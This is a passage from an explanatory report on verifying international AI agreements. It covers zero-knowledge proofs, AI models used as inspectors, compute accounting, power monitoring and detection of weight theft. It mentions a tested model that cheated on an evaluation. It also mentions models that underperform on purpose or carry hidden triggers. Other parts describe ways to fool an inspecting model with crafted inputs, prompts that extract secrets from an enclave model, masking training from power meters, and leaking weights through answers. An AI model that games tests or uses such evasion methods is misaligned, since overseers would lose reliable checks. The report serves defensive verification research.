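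A developer can limit what the tests leak by capping their number and releasing only a pass or fail result. Baker and colleagues also suggest that the approved program could let the inspector's tests run the model but not read individual weights. The developer could ask to read the tests first, but that would make it easier to cheat on them. The inspector also learns less from a pass-or-fail result, which doesn't show how close the model came to the limit.

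### How a developer can prove a score

An enclave's report is only as trustworthy as the chip that signed it. A zero-knowledge proof doesn't rely on a chip, so a developer that hosts the hardware in its own building gains nothing by tampering with it. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) compares proofs with trusted hardware, recomputation and statistical fingerprints. Of these four methods, only a proof rests on cryptographic assumptions alone, and anyone can check it at any later time without the weights.

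*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) sets out the basic procedure. The developer publishes a commitment, such as a cryptographic hash, that fixes the weights without revealing them, then returns a proof with each output. In an inspection, the developer must make the commitment before it sees the questions. Otherwise, it could train a model to give reassuring answers to them.

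The developer next has to express the model's computation as a circuit, a long list of equations linking each number to the ones before it. Proof systems work with whole numbers, but AI chips normally use decimals and round them as they go. The rounding can depend on the order in which the chip adds numbers, and if it changes one token, the rest of the answer can change too. Sable, the system Solberg built, therefore replaces the model with a version that uses only whole numbers, with tables for the steps that are not simple arithmetic.

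The equations use remainders after division by a prime number, which in Sable is 2,130,706,433. This makes the calculations fast, but it could let a developer cheat. With the prime 7, for example, 3 × 4 leaves a remainder of 5, so a developer could claim that 3 × 4 = 5 and pass the check. The proof must also show that every number stays too small for this to happen.

Checking every equation would take the inspector at least as long as running the model, but random checks are much faster. Suppose a developer claims that multiplying two tables of numbers, *A* and *B*, gives a third table *C*, and that each table has 16,384 rows and columns. Repeating the multiplication in the ordinary way takes about 4.4 trillion individual multiplications. The inspector could instead pick a random list of numbers *r* and compare *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*, which takes about 800 million. With Sable's prime, if *C*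 has even one wrong entry, the chance that the two results match is less than one in two billion.

Proof systems for AI extend this idea to tables the inspector never sees. The developer answers random questions about the committed numbers, and the commitment prevents it from changing those numbers to fit the questions. The developer derives the questions from a hash of the proof so far, so the inspector doesn't have to be present. To make the proof zero-knowledge, the developer mixes random numbers into its answers, much as a warhead's host preloads the detectors with a random number of bubbles.

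Finally, the developer can include the grading in the circuit and release only the score. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) suggests using proofs of a model's outputs on benchmark datasets to confirm its accuracy under rules such as the EU's AI Act.

The main drawback for inspectors is that the developer has to see the questions to build the proof, so inspectors would need new questions for every model.

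### Proving times since 2024

The first proofs for large language models were slow to produce. *DiFR* (2025) reports that zkLLM, a 2024 system, took 986 seconds to commit to a model with 13 billion weights and another 803 seconds to prove one forward pass (a single run through the network). Verifying them was much faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that, in tests on a model with 7 billion weights, zkLLM took 388 seconds to produce a proof and 2.4 seconds to verify it.

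*ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025) describes a trade-off behind these times. General-purpose tools can turn many kinds of model into a circuit but are too slow for large ones, while faster tools built for one type are hard to update when designs change. ZKTorch's own general-purpose system is up to six times as fast as an earlier one, but it still took about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion weights, according to *DiFR*. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues) concentrated on much smaller models, and Solberg puts its time for GPT-2 at about 22 seconds on an ordinary processor.

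Two systems from 2026 are far faster. Sable runs on one GPU and takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove a text as to compute it. Solberg compares it with Anthropic's FlashProve, which also runs on one GPU and handles Llama 4 Maverick, a model that uses about 16 billion of its roughly 400 billion weights for each token.

| System | Weights in the model | Time to prove | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
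| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion | 803 seconds per forward pass | Yes |
| ZKTorch (2025) | 7 billion | 2,646 seconds per token | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve (2026) | 400 billion | 9 seconds for 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | Yes |

By default, a FlashProve proof covers only the one token that follows a 1,024-token passage. This suits multiple-choice tests, where the answer is a single letter. At about 111 tokens per second, a test with 500 questions of 1,024 tokens each would take about 77 minutes.

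Longer answers take more work to prove. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports that a leading system for proving whole answers handles 86 to 174 tokens per minute on one machine. At that rate, proving 10,000 answers of 300 tokens each would take 12 to 24 days, though several machines could share the work.

Baker and colleagues estimated in 2025, from zkLLM's figures, that a proof took about 500,000 times as much computing as running the model. Their rough calculation treated a forward pass as processing one token, but one pass can process a whole existing text, so the estimate probably overstates the computing needed to check a finished answer. Solberg finds that Sable is 40 to 64 times as fast as zkLLM, measured by time per weight and token.

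Proving speeds still vary enormously. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), proving 16 tokens of the largest GPT-2 model tested took almost nine minutes on a processor running 32 threads. Storing the weights at 8 bits each instead of 16 made almost no difference.

*Beyond Training* (September 2026) found that none of the four vendors it examined offered such proofs, and concluded that the proofs still needed research and development. It noted that several demonstrations existed for small models, but that proofs cost too much to use at the frontier. FlashProve shows that model size alone no longer prevents their use. Cost still matters, but much less for an inspector who needs one test result than for a company answering millions of customers.

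Proofs can cover a model's training data as well as its answers. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) describes ZKAudit, which lets an outsider check properties of that data, such as whether it contains copyrighted material, without seeing the data or the weights. The models in that work were an image classifier and a recommendation system, both tiny by current standards.

It takes longer to prove that a developer fine-tuned a model as the inspector asked. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* puts the time to prove one training step at two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Proving a 100-step run to bring out hidden abilities would therefore take three to seven hours, and an inspector could easily wait that long.

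### What a valid proof leaves open

Baker and colleagues point out that the earlier proof systems hid a model's weights but not its architecture, which developers often treat as highly sensitive. In these systems, the weights are secret inputs to a circuit. The inspector needs the circuit to check the proof, and it shows how many layers the network has, how wide they are and how they connect.

A developer could hide the dimensions of a model's layers by padding every layer to an agreed maximum size, but doubling both dimensions of a weight matrix quadruples the number of multiplications to prove. The demonstrations of Sable and FlashProve both used models with published architectures, so they don't show whether the extra computation would be practical.

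The proof also applies to the whole-number version of the model, which behaves slightly differently from the original. Solberg reports that FlashProve's version chose a different next token from the original at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. Sable's version of its main test model did so at 13.7% of positions. On two newer models, Sable's version scored within two percentage points of the original on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic. These differences are small enough for many purposes, but a dishonest developer might look for a conversion that damages a dangerous skill. It would be safer to require the developer to serve the whole-number version to its customers too.

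An inspector would also care about exactly what each proof covers. A FlashProve proof still verifies if someone cuts the reply short, so a developer could stop an answer just before the dangerous part. Sable's proof, by contrast, covers the rule for when the model stops and its random choice of each next token.

Repeated proofs can leak the weights as well. Sable is not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that secret weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs. A FlashProve commitment can be used for at most 688,127 batches. The 500-question test would use 21 batches, so one commitment could cover more than 30,000 such tests.

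Some proofs need much less computation but offer weaker security and less secrecy. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes one that checks only selected paths through the network. The developer can produce it in milliseconds, but its security rests on assumptions about how neural networks behave instead of on cryptography. Each proof also has to include some of the weights, which makes it a poor choice for a secret model.

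A valid proof shows only that the committed model gave the reported outputs. If a model deliberately performs below its ability, the proof will correctly confirm its poor score.

### Computing with numbers that nobody can read

Two other branches of cryptography could hide the weights from the inspector and the questions from the developer, without any special hardware.

In secure multi-party computation, several parties calculate a result together and learn nothing about each other's inputs beyond what the result reveals. One method splits each secret number into random shares, one for each party. With two parties, 12 might become 70 and −58. Each party can add its own shares alone, but the parties must exchange messages to multiply two secret numbers, and a language model needs billions of multiplications. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026)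 notes that this communication makes up a large part of the overhead.

Homomorphic encryption lets someone compute on data without decrypting it. The inspector could encrypt questions and send them to the developer, which would run its model on them and return encrypted answers that only the inspector could read.

Duddu and He collect some of the reported running times. With a model of 7 billion weights, one system for multi-party computation took about five minutes per token and another took about eight. A homomorphic system took about ten minutes on a GPU to process 128 tokens with BERT-base, a 2018 model with about 110 million weights. At five minutes per token, the 10,000 answers of 300 tokens would take almost 29 years. For now, an inspector who wants to keep the questions secret is better off with an enclave, despite its weaknesses.

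### An AI model as the inspector

It is much harder to write a program that works like a good investigator, for example by reading unfamiliar code, following a hunch and trying something else. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving such work to an AI model. The two sides agree on the model, its instructions, what it may read and which answers it may give. The model runs in isolation and keeps no memory of what it has read.

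One of their examples is a regulator checking whether a business stores customers' data safely. The business lets the model read its code and database. The model can answer only yes or no, and it is instructed to answer yes only if a breach would endanger customers.

An inspection of weights could work similarly. The inspecting model could question the developer's model, fine-tune it, examine its activations and read its training records, and then report pass or fail. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a mutually trusted AI evaluator as potentially very useful for checking complex properties, but only if AI technology develops favorably.

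Baker and colleagues see an advantage in using AI agents as inspectors, because operators can wipe an agent's memory, while human inspectors can't forget what they learned at the last company.

Shumailov and colleagues report that the H100 and H200 GPUs have no built-in way to guarantee that the memory is wiped, so operators may have to turn the power off and on again between inspections. They also imagine building the agreed model into a chip. The parties could compare X-ray images of the chip with its blueprints, run it inside a radio-proof enclosure and cut the power to erase it.

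Duddu and He built a working system of this kind, though for text documents rather than model weights. They ran three open models with 7 to 9 billion weights in an enclave. In one task, each model answered questions about a private document without revealing protected details such as names, places and dates. They then attacked the models with prompts designed to extract those details.

They tested two defenses. The first was training each model to keep the details back even when someone disturbs its activations to draw them out. They then added a separate model that checked every answer and, if it found a leak, rewrote the answer. The table gives the share of attacks that revealed a protected detail, directly or in a paraphrase:

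| Model | No defense | With training | With training and checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 100% | 20% | 3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 12% | 1% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 59% | 21% | 2% |

The first column shows that an enclave alone doesn't protect secrets if the right prompt can make the model inside reveal them. The defenses help a great deal, but they slightly reduce the model's general knowledge (by 0.6 to 5.3 percentage points) and add delay. An answer took 2 to 3 seconds, checking it took another 8.6, and rewriting it took 29.4.

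The remaining leaks are too frequent to stop a determined attacker. If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, someone who makes 100 attempts has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. The true rates may be higher, because a program identified the protected details and the researchers could not count leaks of any it missed.

These models wrote free text, whereas a model that can answer only yes or no reveals at most one bit per answer, even if an attacker has completely fooled it. Restricting a model to a fixed format therefore protects secrets much better than training it not to reveal them.

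### Who vouches for the inspecting model

Shumailov and colleagues accept that their proposal can't match the guarantees of cryptography, partly because instructions in ordinary language are often too imprecise to define mathematically. The two sides have to trust the model's judgment instead.

The developer fears that the inspecting model will leak secrets, while the inspector fears that it will give a wrong answer. A one-word answer limits any leak to one bit whatever the model does, as long as the isolation holds, but it doesn't prevent a wrong answer. It would therefore make sense to let the inspector choose the model. The developer would still need protection against false accusations. It could receive the model's full reasoning, since most of the secrets in it would be the developer's own, and it could have the right to a second inspection by a different model.

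If the inspector chooses an open model, both sides can study it, but Shumailov and colleagues warn that attackers can also use a copy to prepare inputs that deceive it. A developer could experiment in private until it found, for example, a code comment that made the inspecting model miss a violation. The developer's own model might also produce text that manipulates the inspecting model.

A secret inspecting model would be harder to rehearse against, but the other side would have to take its supplier's word that it had no hidden triggers. Testing the inspecting model for triggers or deliberate underperformance is as difficult as testing the model under inspection. The most capable candidates also come from the companies being inspected. Using several models from rival suppliers would make a coordinated deception less likely, but each additional verdict would release one more bit.

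The model must also be competent. Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model, to check whether the points of a network were colored so that no two connected points had the same color. Across a thousand random networks, it was right 35% of the time, worse than tossing a coin. It recognized just 14% of the correct colorings.

Models have improved enormously since then, but the researchers' proposed remedy still makes sense. They noticed that models were more likely to write correct code for a check than to do the check correctly themselves. An inspecting model should therefore use ordinary programs for exact tasks, such as comparing hashes or adding scores, and use its own judgment only for questions that nobody can write as a program.

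### Fixed questions and exploration

A verdict covers only the question that someone chose in advance. In METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, the result depended heavily on how METR counted the attempts in which the model had cheated. A sealed test would have released a single number, and nobody would have learned of the cheating unless the test's designers had thought to look for it.

Baker and colleagues note that the designers of a fixed test need a lot of foresight. Human inspectors can invent new tests during an inspection, but they need to see intermediate results, which may contain secrets. As a compromise, inspectors could receive a fixed number of bits beyond the yes or no, for instance to show which part of a developer's declaration needs a closer look. Alternatively, volunteers could see everything if they agreed to be physically isolated.

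A longer list of permitted answers helps only with hazards that someone has already thought of. A choice among 64 answers carries 6 bits and could name any of 62 known hazards, with one answer left for "no concern" and one for "something else". If the answer is "something else", the inspector knows there is a problem but not what it is. A page of explanation would solve that, but a page is also long enough to reveal a training method. The developer could review the page before releasing it, but could then remove embarrassing findings, as companies can with evaluators' reports today.

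One compromise would be to let an automated inspector explore freely and use its verdict only to decide whether human inspectors need to visit. A clean result would end the inspection after revealing only one bit. Any other result would lead to a visit under managed access, so the developer would reveal more only when there was a reason.

Automated inspection that releases only a verdict works only if the inspector can find problems that nobody has described to it. In AuditBench, an AI investigator often missed a model's hidden behavior even with the best set of tools. A clean verdict from such an inspector would be weak evidence that a model was safe.

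## Tracking computers and copies instead of reading weights

Every method so far requires a person or a machine to examine the model. Nuclear inspectors mostly avoid examining equipment by measuring the material instead, and several researchers have proposed a similar separation for AI. Inspectors would count chips, work out how much computing the chips did, and keep track of where the model files are and which model is running. They couldn't learn from this whether a model is dangerous, so someone would still have to test it. But they could then check that the tested model is the one in use, and that the developer isn't training another one in secret.

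Baker and colleagues chose to count chips because AI chips are fairly specialized and large numbers of them take up a lot of space. The alternatives are harder to track, since training data and algorithms fit on a drive and electricity has too many other uses. Counting chips also reveals little about the models that run on them. A government might not want to disclose where its data centers are, but Baker points out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

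### Four ways to cheat and six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues divide the work according to how a developer might break an agreement. It could lie about what its computers did, so inspectors need to verify that declared models and answers came about as claimed (goal 1A). It could truthfully declare a model that breaks the rules, so inspectors need to test the declared model (1B). It could also use a declared data center for undeclared work (2A) or have a secret data center (2B). A developer has to get past only one of these checks to cheat, so the system is about as strong as its weakest check.

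They describe six layers of verification. If fully developed, each could cover all four goals by itself, and the others would serve as backup.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign records of what they ran | Secure versions might mean replacing millions of chips |
| Network taps | Separate devices record data passing between computers | The most thorough version needs redesigned hardware |
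| Physical sensors | Meters record power use, and other computers re-run samples of the work | Large margins of error |
| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations in private | Too few people may know, or they may stay loyal |
| Staff interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies | Staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Governments spy on each other | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

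The first layer relies on attestation, which is hard to trust because it comes from a chip in the inspected party's building. Taps and sensors are separate devices, so their makers can design them for security alone and add them to existing data centers.

The last three layers need little new technology. Meta listed 529 contributors to Llama 3 and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini, and any of them might report a large violation. Baker and colleagues suggest that relevant employees regularly visit a building guarded by the inspectors. If all visits are the same length, the employer can't tell who reported something. Relying on employees to report violations will work less well if AI takes over much of the engineering and fewer people know what a company is doing.

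### From a declaration to a re-run sample

In checks that use taps and sensors, the developer first declares each job its computers ran, including the model, data and code. It keeps the files and gives the inspector only their cryptographic hashes, so the inspector would notice any later change to the files.

The inspector then needs a record that doesn't depend on the developer's software. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device for the lines that connect a data center to the outside world. The device hashes everything passing in either direction and sends only the hashes to the inspector. An optical splitter gives the developer a copy of this signal, so the developer can confirm that nothing else is leaking out. The device also changes the timing of messages and some of their technical fields, because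 someone could hide information there. The two sides don't have to trust the same processor, which avoids one of the main problems with information barriers for warheads.

Later, the inspector picks some of the hashes at random, and the developer must send the matching data to a trusted cluster. The cluster is a small group of computers that the inspector supplies and secures, while the developer controls what information leaves the building. It checks the data against the hashes and re-runs the work. If the job was answering customers, the cluster runs the declared model on the same prompts. If the job was training, it starts from one saved version of the model and checks that the declared data and code produce the next saved version.

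The sample can be small. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of records were false, 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of detecting the false reporting, however many records there are. If only 0.01% were false, the same chance of detection would require about 32,000 checks.

The developer has to store its customers' prompts until the inspector has had a chance to request them. Baker and colleagues estimate that storage would add about 0.01% or less to the cost of running the model. Privacy is a bigger problem, and they suggest deleting the records after a few days or letting large customers store their own.

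Re-running training is harder to make secure, because a dishonest developer might invent a training history that passes the checks. Baker and colleagues list extra tests, such as checking whether each saved version of the model has memorized the data it was most recently trained on, but say researchers have tried these methods in only a few experiments.

A tap on the outside lines also misses work whose results stay in the building. To find that work, the inspector has to compare the work declared with the total the chips could have done.

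### A compute balance

This comparison resembles the material balance in a nuclear plant, except that nobody can store computing time, so there are no opening and closing stocks:

unexplained chip-hours = available chip-hours − idle chip-hours − chip-hours needed for the declared work

A chip-hour is one chip available for one hour. The inspector calculates the last term by dividing the operations in each declared job by the number a chip performs in an hour. That number is the chip's peak speed multiplied by its utilization, the share of peak speed that the job achieves.

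Suppose a data center has 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, or 3.6 × 10¹⁸ per hour. It has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Power meters show that chips were idle for 0.9 million of them. The developer declares that it answered customers with 1.44 × 10²⁴ operations at 20% utilization, which takes 2 million chip-hours. It also declares a training run of 5.76 × 10²⁴ operations at 40% utilization, which takes 4 million. That leaves 0.3 million chip-hours, or 4% of the total, unexplained.

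The inspector can confirm the number of operations by re-running samples, but the utilization is harder to establish. Baker and colleagues report that it varies from below 1% to around 90% depending on the job, the hardware and the software, and that training commonly reaches about 50%. If the developer has secretly made its training more efficient, the declared run took less time than it claims. A cautious inspector would therefore assume a high utilization:

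| Utilization assumed for training | Chip-hours credited to training | Unexplained chip-hours | Largest hidden training run, as a share of the declared one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4.0 million | 0.3 million (4%) | 8% |
| 45% | 3.6 million | 0.7 million (10%) | 21% |
| 50% | 3.2 million | 1.1 million (15%) | 34% |

An honest developer that trains at 40% would have to explain the gap in the bottom row. Baker and colleagues suggest helping such developers become more efficient, which would make the accounts more accurate but might also teach a rival to train models faster.

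Accounts of computing depend on records that someone protected at the time, because an inspector can't go back and measure last month's computing. In a nuclear plant, by contrast, the operator can often measure the stock again if the balance looks wrong.

### How much a power meter can reveal

Every operation takes energy, but a given amount of energy can correspond to very different amounts of computing. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much hidden work a power reading leaves possible if the developer is trying to deceive the inspector. The energy per operation depends on the numbers being multiplied, how precisely the chip stores them and the voltage, all of which the developer controls.

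From measurements on NVIDIA A100 chips, they found that in the worst case the meter couldn't rule out hidden work of up to 1.16 times the machine's full capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because they measure capacity in the declared number format, and hidden work might use a faster one. This is a theoretical upper limit, but a schedule they designed to use the same energy as honest work could hide at least 0.41 times capacity. With the tightest restrictions they considered, including letting the inspector re-run the declared work under known conditions, the limit fell to 0.059 times capacity. In the example above, that would still leave room for a hidden job about a quarter the size of the declared training run.

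Meters are better at recognizing what kind of work the chips are doing. When thousands of chips train a model together, they repeat the same steps in unison, so the building's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for this rhythm in simulated data from a data center whose operator had declared that it was only answering customers' requests. With at least two meter readings per second, their method detected at least 96% of training runs that the operator did not try to hide, with false alarms in 1% of cases.

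Only one of eight simulated ways of hiding the rhythm worked. It concealed training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the detection method still caught at least 87% of the runs hidden this way. In small-scale experiments, training this way took 93% to 267% more computing to reach the same quality. Nobody has shown that these results hold in a real data center, but *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) used readings from real hardware, an NVIDIA H200 chip.

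The sensors can also reveal the developer's secrets. Kimpson and colleagues cite earlier work in which observers worked out a model's architecture from a chip's magnetic emissions. A meter that takes two readings per second for a whole building probably reveals much less than a fast sensor next to a single chip, but the fast sensor would be more useful to the inspector. Inspectors who measure warheads face the same conflict between getting useful measurements and protecting secrets.

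### Checking that the tested model is the one in use

Re-running samples provides better evidence than a hash displayed by the developer's server, because it lets the inspector check whether the tested model would have given the answers that customers received.

Companies already have trouble with this when nobody is trying to cheat. *DiFR* describes a comparison of companies that offered the open model Kimi K2 to customers, in which some versions were only 61% to 72% similar to the original on a rough measure of tool use.

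The check is complicated because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. Models normally choose each token partly at random, but a developer can record the seed, the starting value for the random numbers, so that the inspector can repeat those choices. The remaining differences come from rounding, which can vary with what else the chip is processing. In one experiment that *DiFR* cites, 1,000 runs of the same prompt produced 80 different answers, even though the model was set to choose the most likely token every time.

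The *DiFR* method gives the model the prompt and the recorded answer together and checks which token the model would have generated at each position, so that one changed token does not alter everything after it. This is also several times faster than generating a new answer. With the same seed, more than 98% of tokens matched.

Secretly substituting a different model produces more or larger mismatches. After 300 tokens, *DiFR* could distinguish a model from a copy compressed to four bits per weight, with almost no overlap between their scores. A variant that compares compressed records of the model's activations needed only two tokens, but the developer has to supply those records. Smaller changes were harder to detect when the developer and the checker used different chips. With one model, the checker had difficulty detecting a slight increase in the randomness of the model's answers.

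An inspector can't treat every mismatch as cheating. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, measured mismatches that occur without cheating in four open models. Only 0.40% to 1.75% of tokens differed, but 41% to 87% of answers contained at least one difference. Most differences occurred where two tokens had almost equal scores. When the scores were very close, the tokens differed 10% to 40% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% when the scores were furthest apart. A mismatch between tokens with very different scores is therefore much more suspicious, and an inspector can add up such evidence over many answers.

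Baker and colleagues think developers could eliminate the differences by using whole-number arithmetic, recording every seed and re-running entire batches of prompts together. Any mismatch not caused by a rare hardware fault would then be suspicious. Developers might have to change how they run their services, and perhaps accept slower answers.

Even exact re-running checks only the sampled answers. If a developer used a different model for one conversation in a million, 3,200 random checks would have about a 0.3% chance of catching one of those conversations. Such checks can show which model most customers are getting, but a developer could still run a dangerous version for a few selected users.

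### Keeping copies inside

The inspector also needs to know that no copies exist elsewhere. If the developer keeps a model in only a few monitored data centers, guards can search people for drives, but the network connection has to stay open for the model to answer customers.

Limiting the rate of outgoing data slows theft because the weights are so large. At 10 gigabits per second, a thief could copy out a 2-terabyte model in 27 minutes. At 1 megabyte per second, it would take about 23 days, which gives security staff time to notice. If the thief first compressed the weights to half the size, it would still take more than 11 days.

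But the limit can't be too low, or customers won't get their answers. Cankaya and colleagues note that services often send each token separately, with about 200 bytes of packaging. At that size, 1 megabyte per second is enough for only 5,000 tokens per second. Without the packaging, each token would take roughly four bytes, and the same limit would allow 250,000.

A thief who controlled the server could also hide pieces of the weights in normal answers. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) propose that a separate, trusted server re-run a random sample of answers to detect this. In tests on an open model with 30 billion weights, their method limited the hidden information to less than 0.5% of what the answers could otherwise have carried. They estimate that stealing a 1-terabyte model through a service that sends out about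 a terabyte a day would then take more than 200 days instead of one. With the limit of 1 megabyte per second, the same reduction would lengthen the theft of a 2-terabyte model from 23 days to almost 13 years, by which time the model would be worthless.

These estimates assume that the logs are secure, the checking server follows its protocol and the thief has no other way to get data out. They also apply only to large files. In the experiments by Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues, one well-informed attacker sent about 0.03 bits per token undetected over 250 answers. At that rate, sending a terabyte would take more than 260 trillion tokens, but sending a 256-bit encryption key would take about 8,400, or 28 answers of 300 tokens.

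Limiting the data that passes between chips hinders training more than use, because chips that train a model together have to exchange far more data than chips that answer questions. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Such a group could run a model but would be little use in a large training run, and inspectors could verify the wiring without seeing any code. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, includes both limits like these and re-running declared work.

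### How secure the weights are now

Rinberg and colleagues use a five-level scale from 2024 to describe how well a developer protects its weights. Level 1 protection can probably stop amateurs, and level 2 can stop most professional attackers looking for an easy target. Level 3 is meant for stopping criminal syndicates and insiders. Level 4 should stop most standard operations by the most capable state agencies, and level 5 might stop even their top-priority operations. The re-running scheme is meant to help developers move from level 3 to level 4 and to lay the groundwork for level 5.

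Companies' statements don't always match a level on this scale. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said its new security standard was aimed at sophisticated attackers outside government, which is closest to level 3. It also said it had begun to limit outgoing data from the systems that hold the weights. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommended levels 2 to 4, depending on what a model can do, but this doesn't show that the company has reached them. An agreement between rival governments would need level 5, because each side would expect the other's intelligence agencies to try to steal its models.

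### What escapes the count

Counting chips works well when the danger comes from a very large training run, but poorly when it comes from a model that already exists. Training away a model's refusals or running a stolen copy takes so little computing that it would fall within the margin of error. In the example above, one server with eight chips would use 5,760 chip-hours in a month, or 0.08% of the total, while even the most favorable balance left 4% unexplained.

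A stolen copy is also unlikely to be running in a data center that inspectors visit. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) concludes that monitoring what people use models for would give high confidence only if it covered virtually all the relevant groups of chips. Published models are already on computers all over the world.

The count will also become less useful as training gets more efficient, because an equally capable model will take fewer chips to build. Baker and colleagues see verification as a way to keep watch on the most advanced models while others prepare defenses, because they don't think it can hold back a given capability indefinitely. Developers may also learn to spread a training run over many sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that inspectors might then have to monitor data centers with only about 5,000 chips.

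Finding undeclared data centers is a separate problem. Inspectors could follow chips from the factory to the scrapyard, checking random samples along the way, but manufacturers have already sold millions that nobody tracked. Satellite images and tips from intelligence agencies would help, as they do in finding secret nuclear plants.

Much of the equipment doesn't exist yet. Cankaya and colleagues have designed but not built their device, though they expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The trusted clusters would also have to be built, and a thorough system might need a sensor for every AI chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says that power monitoring and physical inspection are usable now, but that meters built into chips, proofs of training and attestation strong enough for a treaty still need research.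 Inspectors could start counting chips and interviewing staff fairly soon, but verifying what the chips computed will take longer.
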